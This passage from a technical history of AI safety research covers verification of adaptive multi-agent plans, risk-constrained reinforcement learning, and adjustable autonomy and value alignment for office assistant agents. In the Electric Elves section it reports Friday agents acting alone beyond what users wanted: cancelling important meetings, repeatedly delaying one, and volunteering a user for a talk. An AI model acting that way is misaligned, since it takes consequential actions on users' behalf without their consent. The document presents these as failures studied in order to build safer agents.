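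Response properties also depend on the order of actions. By the fourth theorem, an operator is not guaranteed to preserve them if it can create a new sequence that ends in an endless loop. Suppose the lander applies "stay" to PAUSING, so that when rover I receives, the lander keeps pausing instead of moving to RECEIVING. No new joint state becomes reachable, and $P_1$ still holds. But the agents can now remain in (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, PAUSING) forever, with F delivering at every step and the lander never receiving, which violates $P_2$.

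| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either type, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition, narrow a condition or delete an action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or "stay" | Safe | Needs checking | Needs checking |
| Add a transition, widen a condition, or move a condition to a new transition to another state | Needs checking | Needs checking | Needs checking |

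The last column differs from the second because a change that makes nothing new reachable in one agent's plan can make something new reachable when the plans are combined. Suppose the lander has a backlog of data and applies "stay" to TRANSMITTING, so that it remains there after transmitting while rover I receives. This doesn't break any invariance property in the lander's own automaton. But Gordon points out that the agents can now get from (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING), which was unreachable before. In that joint state, rover I has to deliver and the lander may transmit, so the next step can break $P_1$.

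An agent with its own plan can therefore remove options without telling anyone, but it must have any other change checked. This is inconvenient because an agent usually learns in order to do something new, and any change that permits a new action must be checked.

### Checking only the part that changed

The original check has already covered most of a plan after a small change, and Gordon's incremental algorithms take advantage of this. The simplest one checks an invariance property after an agent has widened a condition. Suppose the rovers and the lander share a combined plan. In (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING) the lander can only receive, and the next joint state is (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING). The lander now wants the option of pausing instead, with the same next state, so the new joint action is F-deliver ∧ I-deliver ∧ L-pause. To check $P_1$, the algorithm takes two steps:

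1. It looks up whether the previous check reached the joint state in question. If not, no sequence can use the new action, and the algorithm approves the change. Here the check did reach it, so the algorithm goes on.
2. It compares the new joint action with the ones that $P_1$ forbids. Rover I delivers while the lander pauses, which $P_1$ allows, so the algorithm approves the change. It would have rejected the option of transmitting.

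Nothing else needs checking, because the original check covered all the old joint actions and the widened transition leads to a state that was already reachable, so nothing after that state is new. The time this check takes depends on the number of new joint actions and the size of the property, not on the size of the plan. Gordon saw a similarity to Weld and Etzioni's violation test, though hers applies to plans that respond to events.

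A checking algorithm is *sound* if it approves only plans that have the property, and *complete* if it rejects only plans that lack it. An unsound algorithm is dangerous, while an incomplete one causes false alarms. The two-step algorithm is both sound and complete.

Gordon's fast algorithm for response properties is sound but not complete. It checks the joint actions that were already on the widened transition. If they all include the response, some earlier trigger may depend on the response occurring there, so every new joint action must include it too. If at least one lacks the response, the plan was already safe without a response at this point, so the new actions do not need one either. In both cases, the algorithm rejects any new action that includes the trigger, because the trigger would require another response.

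This algorithm rejects the lander's new option. The only old joint action included L-receive, while the new one lacks it and includes the trigger, F-deliver. Yet $P_2$ still holds, because the lander must receive at the next step. The algorithm raises a false alarm because it examines only one transition and not what follows. Gordon suggested running a more thorough check after each rejection. This would remove the false alarms, but the combined method would save time only when the fast algorithm approved the change.

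Other changes can have effects far from where the agent made them. If an agent redirects a transition to a different state, it may open up a whole region of the combined plan. For this case Gordon gave a more general method in three parts:

- The program updates only those joint states that include the altered state of the agent that learned. With three agents of 45 states each, there are 91,125 joint states, and 2,025 of them need updating.
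- From these, it selects the ones that the previous check had reached and starts a new search there.
- In its first step from each, it follows only the altered joint action, and after that it searches as usual.

In the worst case, the new search still covers the whole plan. The method is also limited to properties that don't depend on order or that constrain later events, as $P_2$ does. It cannot guarantee a property that constrains earlier events, such as a rule that a request must come before every delivery.

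### The half-billion-fold speed-up

Gordon compared her algorithms with full checks on randomly generated plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states each and 12 joint actions. She used five invariance and five response properties and ran each six times on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, so each result is an average over 30 runs. The table shows processor times for the 45-state agents. Times for separate plans include updating or rebuilding the combined plan.

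| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect one transition, separate plans | Invariance | 0.405 s | 0.0011 s | About 350 times |
| Redirect one transition, separate plans | Response | 0.771 s | 0.093 s | About 8 times |
| Widen one condition, shared plan | Invariance | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| Widen one condition, shared plan | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

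Gordon reports the last result as a half-billion-fold speed-up, but it applies only to widening a condition in a shared plan, and only to the fast algorithm for response properties. Her general incremental method took 2,424 seconds on the same task, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant.

The result also depends on an unusually slow baseline. The full check took about 48 minutes because it found an average of 12,553 violations per run and started a separate search through the plan for each. An agent needs only one violation to reject a change, so a full check that stopped at the first would probably have been much faster. In the runs where an agent redirected a transition, the full check found no violations and finished in 0.771 seconds. The fast algorithm would be about 130,000 times faster than that, though the comparison is rough because the changes were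 different. The exact ratio is also sensitive to tiny differences in timing, since the speed-up would have fallen by nearly 70 million if the fast algorithm had taken seven microseconds instead of six.

Half of the fast algorithm's verdicts were false alarms for the 45-state agents, and a third were for the 25-state agents. Gordon replied that an agent could try a long series of changes in the time a full check takes for one. This helps if the algorithm will approve an equally useful change. But it rejects every widening that adds a trigger, so an agent that needs such a widening cannot get it approved by trying other changes.

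Gordon also set up the test plans artificially, removing every transition that included the trigger so that each plan would satisfy its response property at the start. The property therefore held at first only because the trigger never occurred. In the rovers' plan, by contrast, F delivers at most steps. The fast algorithm might raise more false alarms in such a plan, because many of the joint actions an agent could add would include the trigger.

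Even so, the timings support the main point of the experiments. As the plans grew from 25 to 45 states per agent, the full check for response properties after a widening became about 30 times slower, while the two fast algorithms still took only a few microseconds. Gordon also implemented the rover example with agents that took turns to evolve their plans. She reported significant speed-ups but gave no figures. In a second application, one of two agents playing a board game evolved its strategy and rechecked it for a type of cyclic behaviour. This application required slightly different automata and operators, and Gordon took it as a sign that the approach would extend to other uses.

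### Outside the model

Gordon's check was correct, but it covered only agents that act in step and correctly observe one another's actions. Suppose that the rovers and the lander are in (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING), and rover I wrongly registers that the lander has transmitted. Rover I moves to DELIVERING, while the lander moves to TRANSMITTING because rover I was receiving. At the next step, rover I must deliver and the lander may transmit, a combination that $P_1$ forbids.

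Gordon acknowledged that her method could not express probabilities or deadlines. A designer could not state that the lander's transmitter works 99% of the time. Nor could a designer require the lander to receive within an hour of F's delivery, so a lander that took a year to respond would still satisfy $P_2$.

The exponential growth in joint states also limits the size of a team. Four agents with 45 states each have about 4.1 million joint states, and five have about 185 million. When one agent changes its own plan, the general incremental method updates one joint state in 45, so a team of five still needs about 4.1 million updates. The fast algorithms avoid this growth, but they work only on a shared plan, and someone has to build and verify that plan in full before the agents can use it. Gordon hoped to combine her approach with symbolic model checking, which can avoid listing every state,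 but she knew of no work that had applied that technique to agents that adapt.

Gordon left open how an agent should repair a plan that fails verification. An agent that cannot find an acceptable change can return to its last verified plan, but it may have had a good reason to leave that plan. The lander's old plan, for instance, relies on a transmitter that no longer works. Gordon suggested that methods from classical planning and from research on revising logical theories might help an agent use a counterexample to correct its plan, and she wanted to compare the time this would take with the time needed to try another change. She also left open which properties would best express Asimov's laws, and thought Weld and Etzioni had only begun to answer this.

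## Learning by trial and error within limits, 1994 to 2004

Gordon's agents had a complete model of one another's plans, with no element of chance. A reinforcement learner usually starts without a model, in a world where the same action can turn out well or badly. Its standard aim is to maximize average reward, which it can do even if its actions occasionally lead to disaster.

### Why a good average can include disasters

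Suppose a cleaning robot has to take its full bin to the floor below. It earns 7 points for using the ramp and 10 for using the stairs, but on one stair run in 200 it falls, and a fall scores −500 instead of 10. The average for the stairs is

$$0.995 \times 10 + 0.005 \times (-500) = 7.45,$$

which is better than 7. A Q-learning robot with accurate estimates will therefore take the stairs every time, and over 400 runs it has about an 87% chance of falling at least once.

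Whether this is a mistake depends on the owner. A company with a thousand robots, for which a fall really does cost 500, does best to send them all down the stairs, but someone with one robot and no money for repairs would do better with the ramp. A penalty above 590 would make the ramp better on average, but the designer can't calculate that figure without knowing how often the robot falls, and the robot can learn this only by falling. It has an even chance of completing 138 runs before its first fall, and until it falls, the stairs will appear to be worth 10.

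### Heger's worst case

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by its worst possible outcome instead of its average outcome. He wrote that decision theorists had suggested many alternatives to expected value, but that most reinforcement learning researchers had ignored the subject. One of his examples, which García and Fernández (2015) reproduce in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compares two policies. The first has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ but may return only $44+2\gamma$. The second always returns $310+2\gamma$. An agent that maximises the average picks the first policy, which gains one point on average but risks leaving the agent 266 points worse off than under the second.

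Heger's algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning, differs from Q-learning in how it revises its estimates. In the reward form that García and Fernández give, the update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the state it has reached. Heger worked with costs, which exchanges the minimum and the maximum. The rule does no averaging, so an estimate can only fall, and it has to start at least as high as the true worst-case value.

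If the cleaning robot starts both estimates at 20 and treats each run as a single decision, one run by each route lowers them to 10 for the stairs and 7 for the ramp. It then uses the stairs until it falls. The estimate for the stairs drops to −500 and stays there, so the robot takes the ramp from then on. One fall is enough to make it switch, however rare falls are, but it doesn't switch until it has fallen.

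Ignoring probability can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose a power cut sends the robot off the edge in one of every million ramp runs, for a score of −510. Once the robot has experienced both accidents, it ranks the stairs above the ramp, although a fall on the stairs is 5,000 times more likely. If it can also earn 0 by staying in the store room, it never leaves again. A single false sensor reading of −500 has the same permanent effect as a real fall.

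Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff, where actions had partly random results. As García and Fernández report, he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. He tried a compromise that values the next state by a mixture of its best and worst actions,

$$r + \gamma\Bigl((1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's but sometimes reached its goal, which Heger's did not.

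In 1994 Heger had suggested a different correction, ignoring bad outcomes less likely than a chosen level $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$ the cleaning robot would take falls on the stairs into account, ignore the power cut and use the ramp. At $\alpha = 1\%$ it would ignore both and use the stairs, so the designer again needs a rough idea of how likely the accidents are. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) also called the pure worst-case approach "typically too restrictive". Their learner gives extra weight to results worse than predicted, and a single parameter sets how much.

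### A ceiling on expected cost

A constrained MDP maximises average reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit $d$. The wet-floor robot, whose best permitted policy crossed the hall on one run in ten, made only one decision per run. In general, an action also affects which states the agent visits later. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) handles this by reducing the problem to a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve very large linear programs.

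The variables are *occupation measures*. Write $x(s,a)$ for the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted by $\gamma$. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ there, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s',\\
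& \sum_{s,a} C(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d, \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires the agent to enter each state as often as it acts there. The solution gives the policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

For a small case, suppose that the stairs still earn 10 and the ramp 7, but the robot now falls on one stair run in ten. It still earns the 10 points, then spends one turn in the workshop, where it earns nothing and incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the discounted turns add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and a robot that takes the stairs $x$ times visits the workshop $0.9 \times 0.1 \times x = 0.09x$ times. That leaves $10 - 1.09x$ turns for the ramp. The total reward is therefore

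$$10x + 7(10 - 1.09x) = 70 + 2.37x.$$

The robot should use the stairs as often as the limit allows. If the limit is 0.45 workshop visits, $x$ can be at most 5. The robot then takes the ramp 4.55 times, so on each working turn it should choose the stairs with probability $5/9.55$, or about 52%. This earns 81.85. A policy with one fixed action per state earns only 70, because it must always take the ramp. Always taking the stairs would lead to 0.83 workshop visits, which exceeds the limit.

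The random choice makes the robot's behaviour awkward to explain, but it is needed in at most one state. A solvable linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables not be negative. Here there is one constraint for each state and one for the ceiling. Each state the robot visits needs at least one action, so at most one state can have two. Systems such as queues may have infinitely many states, and Altman had already shown in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) how to approximate the resulting infinite programs with finite ones.

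The linear program uses a known model, so the robot does not have to explore, and if the model is right, the limit holds from the first action. But if the true rate of falls is one in five, the same policy leads to about 0.86 workshop visits, nearly twice the limit. A robot that had to learn the rate could exceed the limit while learning it.

### Geibel's bound on error states

An expected cost is hard to interpret if the cost is a disaster that ends the run. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, gave a learning algorithm for a more natural limit, on the probability of ever entering an error state. As he and Fritz Wysotzki later explained in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), one can treat this probability as a second return. Let $\bar r_t$ be 1 at the moment the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. The run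 ends there, so the sum of these signals is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the risk of policy $\pi$ from state $s$:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \bar r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr].$$

The agent can learn this value from experience in the same way it learns expected reward. But if the designer discounts the sum by 0.9 per step, an error after 20 steps counts as only about an eighth of an error, so the result understates the risk.

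Geibel's problem is a constrained MDP with error as the cost, but his algorithm needs no model and looks only for deterministic policies. It combines the two returns into a weighted sum, which one can write as $V^\pi - \beta\rho^\pi$, with $V^\pi$ for the expected reward. A separate procedure adjusts the weight while the agent learns. He called the algorithm heuristic, and a search that only varies the weight can indeed miss the best policy. Suppose the robot has three ways down, and the limit on risk is 5%:

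| Route | Expected reward | Risk of a fall | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 10 | 10% | $10 - 0.10\beta$ |
| Lift | 7 | 4% | $7 - 0.04\beta$ |
| Ramp | 6 | 0% | $6$ |

The lift is the best single route within the limit, but no weight $\beta$ gives it the highest sum. The stairs have the highest sum when $\beta$ is below 40, and the ramp does when it is above 40. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the stairs and the ramp would earn 8 on average at a risk of exactly 5%, which is better than any single route within the limit.

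The limit also applies only to a single run, so a robot that starts again every morning with a 5% risk is more likely than not to have fallen after 14 days. García and Fernández point out that under this approach the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate the risk. The robot needs roughly a thousand runs on each of two routes, with about a hundred falls in total, to tell a 4% risk from a 6% risk with any confidence.

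### Only actions that lead towards the goal

Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, restricted the choices available to a learner. They began to combine learning with an old technique from control engineering in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), written with Sascha Engelbrecht. They developed the idea in *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (2001) and gave the fullest account in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

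A *Lyapunov function*, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a number calculated from the state of a system that keeps falling as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling to a halt is an example. Perkins and Barto used such a function as a measure of distance from a goal region $T$. Let $L$ be positive everywhere outside $T$, and let $\Delta$ be a fixed positive amount. Suppose that outside $T$ every action available to the agent either takes it into $T$ or satisfies

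$$L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta$$

for every state $s'$ that may result. Then from any state $s$ the agent reaches $T$ within $\lceil L(s)/\Delta\rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Otherwise $L$ would have dropped to zero or below while the agent was still outside $T$, where $L$ is positive.

For instance, if every move available to a robot brings it at least half a metre closer to its charging dock, a robot that starts 7 metres away arrives within 14 moves. This holds even if it chooses moves at random or follows badly mistaken estimates, because the proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. The method therefore protects the agent during learning as well as afterwards. Gordon's agents had to check each new plan, whereas here the designer checks the actions once and the learner can switch among them freely. Perkins and Barto also doubted whether Gordon's model checking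 would work on the problems they studied, which have infinitely many states.

Along the way $L$ never rises above its starting value. The robot therefore cannot reach a staircase 8 metres from the dock, but the theorem does not rule out its reaching one at 3 metres. To prevent that, the designer has to find a different function that is high near every hazard and still falls steadily towards the goal.

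A second theorem covers chance. It requires $L$ to have an upper limit $U$ outside $T$. At each step the agent must have a probability of at least $q$ of picking a suitable action, and that action must succeed with a probability of at least $p$. With $n = \lceil U/\Delta\rceil$, the probability of still being outside $T$ after $mn$ steps is at most

$$(1 - p^nq^n)^m.$$

The bound shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, so the agent eventually arrives with probability 1. If $n$ is 14 and every action is suitable but works only 90% of the time, the bound is about 7% after 140 steps. If suitable actions always work but the agent picks one only 10% of the time, $q^n$ is $10^{-14}$ and the bound stays close to 100% over any realistic period.

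### The pendulum and the robot arm

Perkins and Barto's first test was a simulated pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down. The agent has to bring it almost to a standstill in the upright position, but the motor is too weak to lift it directly and has to swing it back and forth. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the speed and $u$ the motor's turning force, the energy and its rate of change are

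$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac12\dot\theta^2, \qquad \dot E = \dot\theta\,u.$$

The energy $E$ is 0 at the start and 2 when the pendulum stands upright. Pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy, and once $E$ reaches 2 the agent can switch off the motor and let the pendulum rise. The Lyapunov function is therefore $2 - E$.

They compared four agents. The first could choose only between a strong and a weak push in the direction of motion, with a correction near points where the pendulum might stall. The second could also push steadily to the left or right, which may take energy out. The third had only the steady pushes. The first three agents could switch off the motor when the energy reached 2. The fourth could not, but it had the steady pushes and a standard controller for balancing near the top. Each agent learned over 20,000 practice trials in each of 25 runs, with a 10% chance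 of a random action at every step. A test without random actions followed each practice trial and was cut off at 900 seconds.

| Agent | Reached the goal in first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every action adds energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| 2: some actions add energy | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Cut off |
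| 3: steady pushes only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Cut off |
| 4: no use of energy | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Cut off |

Only the first agent was guaranteed to succeed in the tests, and it was the only one that never failed them. The second could use the same reliable actions but did not have to, and pushing steadily in one direction can keep the pendulum in a cycle that never reaches the goal. In practice runs, this agent always succeeded because random exploration broke up such cycles. Perkins and Barto apply their second theorem here with $q = 0.1$, but only two of the four actions reliably add energy, so exploration alone ensures only $q = 0.05$. Either value is enough to prove that the agent eventually reaches the goal.

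The guarantee made the final performance worse. After training, the first agent took about 12% longer than the fourth to swing the pendulum up. The constraint forbids pushing against the motion near each turning point. This push is harmless, and the fastest swing-up includes it because it turns the pendulum around sooner, though it loses a little energy.

The results for a simulated three-jointed robot arm were similar. In the last 100 rounds of tests, the constrained agent's average cost was again higher, by about 13% (320 against 284 for the unconstrained agent). In the worst single test, however, its cost was 2,412, compared with 244,510 for the unconstrained agent.

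In another experiment, random disturbances kept knocking the pendulum over, so no controller could hold it up permanently. The disturbances also guaranteed that the pendulum would eventually be upright again, whatever the agent did. This guarantee applied even to an agent that could only push steadily or not push at all, but with that agent the pendulum stayed down throughout some 999-second tests. With actions designed to bring the pendulum back up, it was near upright for more than a third of the time even in the worst test. A guarantee that the pendulum will eventually be upright with probability 1 is therefore weak unless it includes a useful time limit.

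### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it guarantees | When | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heger | The best possible worst case | After learning, once the agent has met the bad outcomes | The rewards, and a high enough starting estimate |
| Altman | Expected cost within the ceiling | From the first action, if the model is right | All transition probabilities, rewards and costs |
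| Geibel | No proven bound; the algorithm looks for a policy with acceptable risk | After learning | Which states are errors, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Perkins and Barto | Arrival at the goal region, without $L$ rising above its starting value if descent is certain | From the first action, including while learning | A Lyapunov function, and actions that all reduce it |

Only Heger's and Geibel's learners can start without a model, and they learn about disasters by experiencing them. That is acceptable in a simulation or for a robot that survives a fall, but not for a robot that a fall would destroy. The other two methods avoid this problem by requiring the designer to supply knowledge that learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

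Perkins and Barto acknowledged that they knew the equations of motion in all their examples, and that in such cases the agent could learn in simulation, where safety during learning does not matter. Learning on the real machine is most useful when the designer does not know exactly what the agent will face. For that situation, they pointed to functions that control engineers had devised to work for a whole class of systems. They conjectured that an agent restricted by such a function could learn safely on any system in the class, but left this for future work.

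## Handing decisions back to people and aligning values, 2000 to 2004

Perkins and Barto relied on a designer who knew the physics of the machine. The designer of an office assistant has less information, because the right decision often depends on something only the user knows, such as whether she intends to go to a meeting. David Pynadath, Milind Tambe and their colleagues at the University of Southern California addressed this with *adjustable autonomy*, in which the agent decides when to act alone and when to hand the decision to a person. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter worked on *value alignment*, which means making an agent's goals agree with its user's, so that the user could trust the agent's own choices.

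### Friday's mistakes

In the Electric Elves project, each member of a research group had an agent called Friday. It could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch, and track its user's location through a handheld computer with GPS. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong with the first version.

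In that version, whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees from the answers, each of which reached a decision through a series of questions about the facts. One tree chose an action and the other determined whether to ask the user first.

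When the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time waiting for news that never came. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Once this version was running around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
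- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time limit and too few examples.

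The trees predicted what a user would do but had no measure of how bad a wrong prediction would be, so wrongly cancelling a meeting with the director counted no more than wrongly delaying a chat by 15 minutes. The time limit made this worse, because the agent acted if the user did not reply in time, whatever was at stake. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to account for how serious each mistake was, but only from a very large amount of training data.

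### How long to wait for an answer

Their replacement was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps in which the agent can hand over a decision, take it back, or change the team's arrangements to gain time. H stands for the human user, A for the agent, and D for a change such as delaying the meeting. For example, H(5)A means that the agent asks the user and decides alone if she has not replied in five minutes.

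To compare strategies, one needs the value of the user's decision, $q_H$, the value of the agent's own decision, $q_A$, the cost $W(t)$ of leaving the matter open until time $t$, and the probability density $p(t)$ of a reply at time $t$. If the agent asks and takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected utility is

$$\int_0^T p(t)\,\bigl(q_H - W(t)\bigr)\,dt \;+\; \bigl(q_A - W(T)\bigr)\int_T^\infty p(t)\,dt.$$

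The first term covers a reply that arrives in time, and the second covers the case in which the agent has to decide.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 4. A room full of waiting colleagues costs half a point a minute. Delaying the meeting by 15 minutes costs 2 points, but nobody has to wait during that time. If the user is equally likely to reply at any moment, the best strategy depends on how quickly she usually does so:

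| Average time to reply | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Delay 15 minutes, ask, then decide alone if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | **9.5** | 8.0 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 7.5 | **7.7** |
| 60 minutes | **4** | −20 | 3.3 |

The delay is worthwhile only when the user is neither quick nor slow to respond. A quick user does not need the extra time, and a slow one will probably not reply even with it. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that no single strategy is best in every setting, and that for any number of delays, there is some setting where the best strategy uses exactly that many.

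They also worked out when an agent should take a decision back from a person. In their example, the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply never changes, so an agent that was right to wait at the start is still right to wait an hour later. A time limit helps if the harm grows faster as time passes or a reply becomes less likely.

In the Electric Elves, users took about five minutes on average to reply at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld computer. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. A fixed five-minute limit could not suit all of these cases. It worked tolerably when Friday's judgement was nearly as good as the user's, but badly when a mistake would be serious.

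### Meetings as a Markov decision process

Scerri and colleagues used an MDP to choose the strategy. For a meeting, each state records who has control of the decision, whether the user has replied, the time relative to the meeting, the meeting's status and the user's location. Friday can ask the user, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user will attend. The transition probabilities describe how likely the user is to reply or move in the next short interval. Because the model divides time finely, it has 2,800 states for each meeting.

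The reward includes the value of the meeting and an extra amount if the user attends. The model subtracts penalties for delaying the meeting, keeping people waiting and contacting the user, which is more disruptive through a message to her phone than through a box on her screen. The penalty for a delay depends on its length and on how many people it affects, and the penalty for a fourth delay is infinite. This infinite penalty works as a hard constraint that prevents Friday from again delaying a meeting 50 times.

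Solving the MDP gives a policy that can change strategy as the user moves around. For one class of meetings, Friday would ask the user, wait if she did not reply, and eventually delay the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. In tests of the model, Friday made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing them over increased. It consulted its user most when the penalty for a delay was moderate, and acted more independently when that penalty was very low or very high.

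The model treats a user's reply as correct. If she asks for 15 more minutes, Friday plans as if she will arrive by then, although she may take longer.

### Four kinds of safety constraint

A Markov decision process weighs every consideration against the others, but some users wanted to rule out particular decisions altogether. They might know, for instance, that they always answered questions in their office, but could not be expected to express this as transition probabilities. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) therefore added constraints that override the reward. Pynadath and Tambe presented the work in its subtitle as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

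| Constraint | What the policy must ensure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent never reaches the state | A meeting at noon |
| Forbidden action | The agent never reaches the state and takes the action there | Any action except asking, if the user is in her office when the meeting is due |
| Required state | The agent eventually reaches the state | Colleagues know whether the user is coming |
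| Required action | The agent eventually reaches the state and takes the action there | Asking the user while she is at her desk |

Some Electric Elves users did forbid their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. In probabilistic terms, if the agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$, a forbidden state $s$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{reach } s \mid s_0, \pi) = 0,$$

while for a required state the probability must be 1.

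Pynadath and Tambe modified value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state, to also account for the constraints. Prohibitions spread backwards through the states, which could rule out actions the user had not explicitly forbidden. Suppose that when a large meeting is due to start, a user requires Friday to consult her and do nothing else, but she also forbids it to consult her after six. Friday then has no permitted action when a large meeting is due to start at 6:15, so that state becomes forbidden. Any earlier action that might lead to it is forbidden too, such as delaying a large meeting from five o'clock until 6:15.

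To satisfy a requirement, the agent has to consider every future its action could lead to. Before a meeting, which has a definite end, an action guarantees that a requirement will be met only if every state it might lead to also guarantees it. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm was correct, and Scerri and colleagues describe it as finding optimal policies that respect the constraints. A large reward therefore cannot lead the agent to violate a constraint, as it could in the wet-floor example.

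Requiring a probability of exactly zero is strict when outcomes are uncertain. If a user forbids every state in which she is late for a meeting, traffic might make her late, so the only safe policy is to cancel all her meetings in advance. If she also forbids cancellation, no policy satisfies both constraints. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints avoided such contradictions because their agent could always satisfy them by doing nothing.

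Pynadath and Tambe dropped or weakened several assumptions of the 1994 planner. Their model includes the user's movements and replies, so Friday is no longer the only cause of change. Friday's actions can have uncertain results, and the model penalizes waiting, so doing nothing is no longer automatically safe. Friday can also ask for help, which none of the planner's four repairs allowed. But an MDP agent still has to know its current state. Friday cannot observe whether a user means to attend a meeting, so it uses the user's location as a rough guide.

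The designer must also supply probabilities that the 1994 planner did not need, and the proof depends on them. As with the planner, users are protected only by the rules they think to write down, and those rules can refer only to facts the model records. If the model does not record who is attending a meeting, a user cannot forbid Friday from cancelling meetings with the director.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some users to more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The group also held seven auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings. Other agents picked the speaker in five of them, once after only four of the nine users had bid. People stepped in twice because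 of exceptional circumstances.

Scerri and colleagues judged that the MDP consistently made sensible decisions. The figures measure activity, and they show that people and agents shared the work. But to show that the constraints made Friday safer, one would have to count the harmful actions it took with and without them.

### Giving an agent its user's values

Friday interrupted its user because its own judgement was worse than hers. In *User-Agent Value Alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) asked instead how to make an agent's judgement trustworthy. They started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who wants different things. An employer, for example, might pay a salesperson a commission so that the salesperson earns the most by serving the company.

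The designer of an artificial agent can write its incentives directly as a reward function. But the user and the agent may not describe the world in the same terms. A passenger may care about arriving relaxed, while the program driving the car senses only speeds and distances. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions necessary for trust between two such parties and proved that it is always possible to create them.

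*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) summarises the approach. *Structural alignment* means the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also matter to the agent. *Functional alignment* means the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. If an agent is structurally aligned, the designer can make it functionally aligned by adjusting the numbers in its reward function.

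A little probability shows why. Let $y$ be the features the user cares about, $U(y)$ her utility, $x$ the features the agent can represent, and $a$ the agent's action. Structural alignment holds if, once $x$ is known, the action gives no further information about $y$:

$$P(y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x).$$

The designer then sets the reward for each $x$ to the user's expected utility in that situation:

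$$R(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,U(y).$$

For any action, it follows that

$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,U(y) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,R(x) = E[R \mid a].$$

The action with the highest expected reward is therefore also the one with the highest expected utility for the user.

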